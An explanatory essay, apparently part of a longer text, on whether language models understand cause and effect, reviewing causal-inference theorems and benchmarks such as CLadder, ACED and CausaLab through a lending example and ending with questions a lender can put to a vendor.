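A lender may warn its customers not to read a model's explanations as causal advice, yet the company that sold it the model may make the bolder claim that the model itself understands cause and effect. If that were true, a town official could ask the model whether moving families north would help them repay their loans, instead of running a housing lottery to find out. But the claim can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

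| Ability | In the lending example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model states that where people live can affect their debts | Compare its statements with established findings, and include false ones |
| Calculation | Given the causal graph and the repayment rates, the model works out the effect of moving north | Set problems with invented names and rearranged arrows |
| Experiment | The model proposes a housing lottery, reads the results and recommends a policy | Give it a hidden system and a limited number of trials |
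| Internal model | The model's activations represent what affects what, and its answers depend on them | Edit the activations, or adapt the model to a new task that needs the same knowledge |

Enthusiasts for "causal AI" tend to confuse recalling or calculating causal relationships with discovering them. According to *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, in Communications of the ACM, causal AI models can discover valid links that people might otherwise miss. The article also cites research by Emre Kiciman of Microsoft and colleagues, in which language models wrote correct causal arguments about 97% of the time on basic tasks and 86% of the time on harder ones. Those percentages measure recall, or at most calculation, and are not evidence that the models can discover anything.

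In the same article, Pearl describes how people supply qualitative assumptions about what affects what, the causal method works out which quantities would answer the question under those assumptions, and machine learning estimates those quantities from data. If the official enters the graph of the wrong town, the software will make the wrong adjustment and give the wrong answer. Kiciman's team also uses language models, under human oversight, to help design such analyses and reports halving the design time, though someone still has to vouch for the graph.

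### What observation cannot settle

The theoretical case against these claims starts from the causal hierarchy theorem, in which Bareinboim and colleagues showed that observations almost never settle every question about interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) strengthens this earlier result by showing that they never do. The lender's records are one example, because they fit two different towns.

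*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much causal information is missing from observational data. In one family of systems, a description of everything observation could reveal can stay the same length as the number of variables increases, while a description of what interventions would do grows with the square of that number. Going from 10 variables to 20 roughly quadruples the missing information, and collecting more records doesn't reduce it. This is a worst case, and the gap may be smaller in many real systems.

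These results apply only to a learner that has nothing but observations of the system and makes no assumptions about causes, so they don't rule out every way a language model might learn about causes.

Zečević and colleagues made a different argument in *Causal Parrots* (2023). *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) summarises it as the claim that language models recite correlations over causal facts in their training text instead of performing inference. Pearl makes a similar point in the magazine article, where he says the models learn from authors who already have causal models of the world, without encountering any of the underlying data. A language model that has read about the Moving to Opportunity experiment could correctly recall, as it could any other fact, that moving young children to better neighbourhoods raised their later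 earnings.

The parrot argument is another explanation for good answers, not a proof that the answers must be bad. A model that reliably recites trial results would be useful to a doctor, but much less useful to the official, because nobody has run the trial in that town.

### What text and practice can add

Much of the text used to train language models describes interventions. In the earlier example of the invented drug, a model trained on hospital records would link the drug with survival. But a model trained on a published trial could learn that the drug lowers survival, because researchers intervened and recorded what happened. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, since the text isn't a purely observational record of the drug. However, the model learns only about experiments that someone has already run.

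Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2023 that passive training can teach an agent how to experiment. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, they trained agents to imitate experts who first tested which variables mattered and then used the answer. The agents could apply this strategy to causal links that never appeared in their training. However, the strategy only works if the agent can intervene when it is deployed. An agent given only a lender's records, for example, cannot run experiments to find out what causes what.

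A third reply goes in the opposite direction. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to that environment. Their proof shows how to reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions.

The lender can illustrate the idea. Suppose a repaid loan earns £300 and a default costs £700, so lending breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. An agent must lend to everyone or no one, without seeing individual applications. The council assigns a randomly chosen share q of residents to the north and the rest to the south, and tells the agent what q is. In the town where moving helps, the repayment rate is

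60% + 20% × q

so the best agent starts lending once q passes one half. In the town where moving makes no difference, 72% of people repay whatever q is, and the best agent always lends. Someone who watched the agent's decisions at different values of q could therefore tell which town it was in, without asking it anything.

The result extends to imperfect agents. Regret, written δ, is how far an agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt show that the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. If the agent waited until q reached 0.55 before lending, it would lose at most £10 per applicant. An observer who already knew the 60% figure for the south would then estimate the repayment rate in the north at 78% instead of 80%.

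The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must do well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which are changes to a variable that don't depend on any other variable, such as sending everyone north. It must also know which change was made. Its decision must not affect the environment that determines its payoff. This condition allows prediction and diagnosis but excludes most tasks where an agent acts in several steps. Finally, the best decision must depend on the environment. The result holds for almost all such tasks, and the exceptions are finely balanced ones. No one has shown that a commercial language model meets these conditions in any real domain.

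The two theorems are compatible. As Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can't adapt to every change unless its training somehow determined which variables affect which, and observations alone generally don't determine that. Experiments have to test whether current models adapt well.

### When the names carry the answer

Models that are good at recall may still report causes that aren't there. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) cites evaluations in which GPT models often reported a causal link between two events in a passage when there was none. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but seldom state that two events are unrelated. Some Qwen models made the opposite mistake, refusing to infer a cause because the passage supposedly lacked information.

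A model can also recall an answer instead of calculating it. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) took questions that already contained a causal graph and the relevant probabilities, and replaced "smoking" with X₁ and "cancer" with X₂, which left the calculation unchanged. Yet on questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%. On questions about plain association, where the models had already been close to guessing, accuracy hardly changed. The drop was largest for topics where everyday knowledge suggests an answer: 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for stories about smoking. Nine much larger models lost an average of 6.7 points.

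Yu and Zhou found bigger drops on two other benchmarks, but those drops are harder to interpret. The questions were about everyday causes, and with every noun replaced, even a person might not know what was likely to cause what. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

### A benchmark with shortcuts

Yu and Zhou's questions about interventions come from CLadder, one of the most widely used tests of causal calculation, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Its program picks a causal graph, some probabilities and a story, turns them into a short paragraph with a yes-or-no question, and computes the right answer. The questions cover all three rungs of the causal ladder. Since the program can produce new questions, a model can't simply have memorised the answers.

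A model can, however, learn patterns in the questions the program generates. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and found that recent reasoning models answered more than 90% of them correctly. A random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, scored 87% after they trained it on superficial features such as question length, whether the first probability is larger than the second, and whether the word "increase" appears.

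Many of CLadder's questions, adapted here to the lender, take this form: "60% of people in the south repay and 80% of people in the north repay. Will moving someone north increase the chance that they repay?" Comparing the two percentages nearly always gives the answer that CLadder marks as correct, but the same shortcut would be right in only one of the two towns. For questions about whether two causes of a shared effect influence each other, the correct answer depends only on whether the question contains a negation.

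| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.8% | 94.7% |
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Two causes of a shared effect | 100% | 94.5% |
| Direct effect, leaving out intermediate steps | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| What would have happened under fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% |

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed one or all of the probabilities, which makes the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Smaller deletions could have larger effects. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about zero.

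The same models scored between 49% and 52% on CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract names, which is no better than guessing. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely picked up CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. Their own training runs show that models need few examples to learn these patterns. Four open models of different sizes started with scores between 52% and 64%, and all passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

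This is strong evidence that a high score on CLadder doesn't establish an ability to calculate causal effects, but weaker evidence that the models lack that ability. The main reason to doubt that they lack it is the last row of the table. On questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, the random forest does no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 gets 94% right. Known shortcuts can't explain that result. GPT-5.5 also did about as well on CLadder's questions with nonsense names (94.1%), unlike the models that Yu and Zhou tested without written reasoning. And the random forest scored 79% on CounterBench, far above the language models, so the language models probably don't rely on the same set of features. When the graph is missing, the remaining numbers may also provide clues about what it was.

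A better test keeps the topic and changes the structure. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) wrote pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. For example, the answer to "Do umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is no, while the answer to "Does the monsoon cause both?" is yes. They trained models on one question from each pair and tested them on the other, so a model that matched by topic would tend to get the test question wrong. They also included events with a different causal structure, which reverses the answers to the same two question forms. Models trained only on final answers did poorly, and training on intermediate reasoning steps helped.

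Models do seem able to learn calculation in a general form. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) used language models to write small causal systems as computer programs whose variables all have meaningless names. Running a program gives the right answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual, so the researchers could train models on as many questions as they liked. The training improved the models' answers about unfamiliar medical systems and on tests that other researchers had built. Because the names used in training were meaningless, recalling facts about the variables can't explain the improvement. In all these questions, though, the model is given a complete description of the causes.

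### Finding a hidden fault

The official's problem is harder because no one can supply the graph. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can investigate a system for themselves. Each test is a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The agent, a language model that takes actions and sees the results, can adjust about 25 controls and read 26 signals. Some controls act on the hidden cause, while others relieve a symptom, do harm or do nothing. The names are realistic, but a program assigns their roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help.

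In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, but the best setting is 25.6. Changing to that setting raises the typical weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because a hidden difference between planting groups affects all three.

The agent has 32 turns and 15 experiments. It can record 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on 400 new ones, run code on the data, or submit an answer. The answer has to include a fix and a causal account, which names a signal that marks the hidden cause, lists the misleading correlates, and states which way each true lever works. Chen and colleagues score a fix a by how much of the best fix's improvement it recovers:

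B(a) = (U(a) − U(∅)) / (U(a*) − U(∅))

U is the expected true output, ∅ means doing nothing, and a* is the best fix that a search of the simulator can find. Harmful fixes score zero, and a fix needs at least 0.9 to pass. If the greenhouse figures were averages, a fix that raised the yield to 1,000 grams would recover 310 of the possible 350 grams, score 0.89, and fail. Chen and colleagues accept a fix only if the causal account passes too.

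Each system has one of nine hidden structures, designed to make an agent fail if it picks a fix from correlations. The last three columns show the percentage of systems that each model fixed, whether or not it explained them correctly.

| Structure | The trap | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A mere correlate of the output looks like a cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
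| Selection | The records leave out some units in a misleading way | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Reversal | The helpful direction looks harmful | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Single route | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate | One control improves the reported output but not the true one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too little and too much both fail | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Synergy | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
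| Competing causes | Two separate faults each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms the other, and there is a second fault | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The Opus figures come from all 540 test systems. The figures for the other two models come from three runs on 54 systems, six per structure, so small differences between columns mean little.

On that smaller set, Chen and colleagues accepted 43% of GPT-6 Astra's repairs, 32% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model scored below 4%. In a separate test with yes-or-no questions that named the effect to check, nine of 17 models got at least 96% right in at least one set-up. Answering a well-defined causal question is evidently a different skill from working out which question to ask, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was among those nine models and GPT-6 Astra wasn't.

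Because the simulator can grade every experiment, Chen and colleagues could see where each investigation went wrong. These are the percentages of systems in which each model reached each step in its first run.

| Step | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a true lever on its own | 94 | 91 | 59 |
| Changed it in the helpful direction | 89 | 87 | 44 |
| Tried a fix that works | 50 | 44 | 39 |
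| Recommended a fix that works | 50 | 50 | 39 |
| Also explained the mechanism | 41 | 43 | 17 |

Opus often never tested the right control by itself, or tested it only in the direction that the misleading records suggested. The two GPT-6 models usually found the right control but missed the dose or a second control needed alongside it. Across all 12 models, agents that tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely failed by misreading a clear result. When there were two faults, agents tended to stop after one. In three systems, Opus worked out the exact policy for the two subgroups but left out the fix for the other fault.

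Some of these failures may have little to do with causal reasoning. Agents normally see only the latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the full history, they accepted 56% of its repairs instead of 41%. Doubling the number of experiments raised the share of repairs accepted from Opus by 13 points. Results also vary by chance, and GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs on the same systems gave 43%, 22% and 31%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separating failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search would take further experiments.

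One short script ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose. It fixed 52.8% of the 540 systems, compared with 36.5% for Opus, and nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on the smaller set. The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, and it was poor at stating the mechanism. Nobody would say it understands greenhouses, so although a working repair shows that an agent ran the right tests, which is valuable, it is not enough to show that the agent has a correct account of the causes.

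### Right predictions, wrong mechanism

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's predictions separately from its account of the causes. It puts agents in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations link the properties of crystals. An agent reads past measurements, can adjust some properties of one crystal, and must predict the frequency of another. It must also state which properties it thinks affect which. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from past measurements alone, but its causal graphs scored only 0.47 out of 1. This score combines the share of its arrows that were right with the share of the true arrows that it found. When GPT-5.2 could also run experiments, its predictions were right less often, at 80%, but its graph score rose to 0.80.

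The other crystal's remaining properties are visible, so predicting its frequency is a question of association, the bottom rung of the ladder, and an agent with good records can answer it without a correct causal graph. Experiments help determine the graph's arrows, but agents often stopped too early to benefit fully. Both successful and failed runs left about half the experiments unused, and the failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted the agent's own data. Adding one step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against the data raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

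Older models did badly at recovering a whole causal graph from very small samples. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave agents 15 to 50 rows of data and a few interventions. On a similar scale from 0 to 100%, a long-established algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, randomly drawn graphs scored 23.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. The algorithm drew few arrows, but two thirds of them were right, compared with about a third for each language model. Sonnet did slightly better without interventions (36.1%) than with them. Random graphs score this well because the true graphs contain so many arrows, so Deb and colleagues present their results more as a test of the benchmark than of the models.

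Papers differ in what they count as an intervention, so readers need to check. In the experiments by Yang and by Deb, a simulator changes a variable and returns the result. Roy and Parbhoo's "interventional agents" instead query a language model about whether one variable would change if someone set another, and a separate program combines the answers. Because no variable is actually set, the answers add no new evidence about the world, though they can organise information the model already has or can infer from the question.

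Roy and Parbhoo offer this method as a way round a limit that they prove for models trained to pick the right causal graph from a list of correlations. If the texts describing two candidate graphs are nearly identical, the model's scores for them must be nearly identical too:

score difference ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

Here δ measures how different the model's representations of the two texts are, B is the maximum size of its weights, and κ is the maximum size of its representation of a text. A hundredfold drop in δ cuts the largest possible difference by a factor of ten. The proof assumes that training barely changes the model's representations of text. This simplification is common in theoretical work, but training can change the representations considerably, so the limit may not apply to the models that people use.

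### Orbits without Newton

None of these tests checks for a causal model inside the network. One way to check is to see what the network can draw on in a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used planetary motion, because the history of science supplies a comparison. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton found the law of force behind those shapes, and this law can also be used to answer questions that Kepler's patterns cannot, such as what would happen if the sun lost half its mass.

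The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It learned to predict positions accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that had already learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples to predict the remaining forces correctly. The transformer predicted them poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law. When the researchers repeated this with different sets of solar systems, they got different formulas.

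Vafa and colleagues turned the idea into a general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They choose a theory of the domain, adapt the network separately to each of many small made-up datasets consistent with that theory, and examine its predictions for inputs the dataset leaves out. If the network relies on the theory, it should treat two inputs alike whenever they represent the same situation under the theory, and usually treat them differently when they don't. In the board game Othello, two move sequences that lead to the same position represent the same situation. The networks they tested tended instead to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is all that predicting the next move requires.

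An ordinary probe might miss this, because a network's activations can contain the board position even if the network doesn't use it. The inductive bias probe could instead miss a good model of the forces that the network contains but fails to draw on after brief training. The orbit network was also trained only on coordinates, unlike a language model trained on physics textbooks. Still, the experiment shows that a network can predict motion extremely well, even in unfamiliar solar systems, without having learned the law that produces it. The network didn't adapt well, so the result is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires a causal model only in agents that do.

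### Questions for the seller

Suppose a company offers the lender a model that it says understands the causes of default. The lender should ask which ability the company means and request evidence of that ability. If the company cites a high score on a set of causal questions, the lender should ask how well a simple model does on the same questions, and how far the score falls without the causal information. If the product estimates effects from the lender's records, the lender should ask who drew the causal graph and what evidence would show that the graph is wrong.

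An assessment should also identify which rung of the ladder of causation the claim concerns. Evidence that the model predicts who will repay doesn't show that it can predict what would happen if the council moved people north, let alone what a particular borrower would have done there.

Researchers have published so much about neighbourhoods and debt that it is easy to mistake a model's recall for insight. A model's correct answer that the effect of moving depends on a child's age may only repeat published findings. To test whether the model can do more, the lender could use a study that appeared after the model's training, or an invented town whose causes the lender has chosen.

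As a final test, the lender can give the model the two towns' shared records and the graph of the town where moving helps, then ask how southerners' repayment would change if they moved north. The answer should be a rise of 20 points. Replacing "north", "south" and "income" with made-up words should leave that answer unchanged. Keeping the original words but reversing the arrow between address and income should change it to zero. If the lender leaves out the graph, the answer should be that the records fit both towns, along with a way to tell them apart, such as a lottery, because giving a single figure would require guessing the town.
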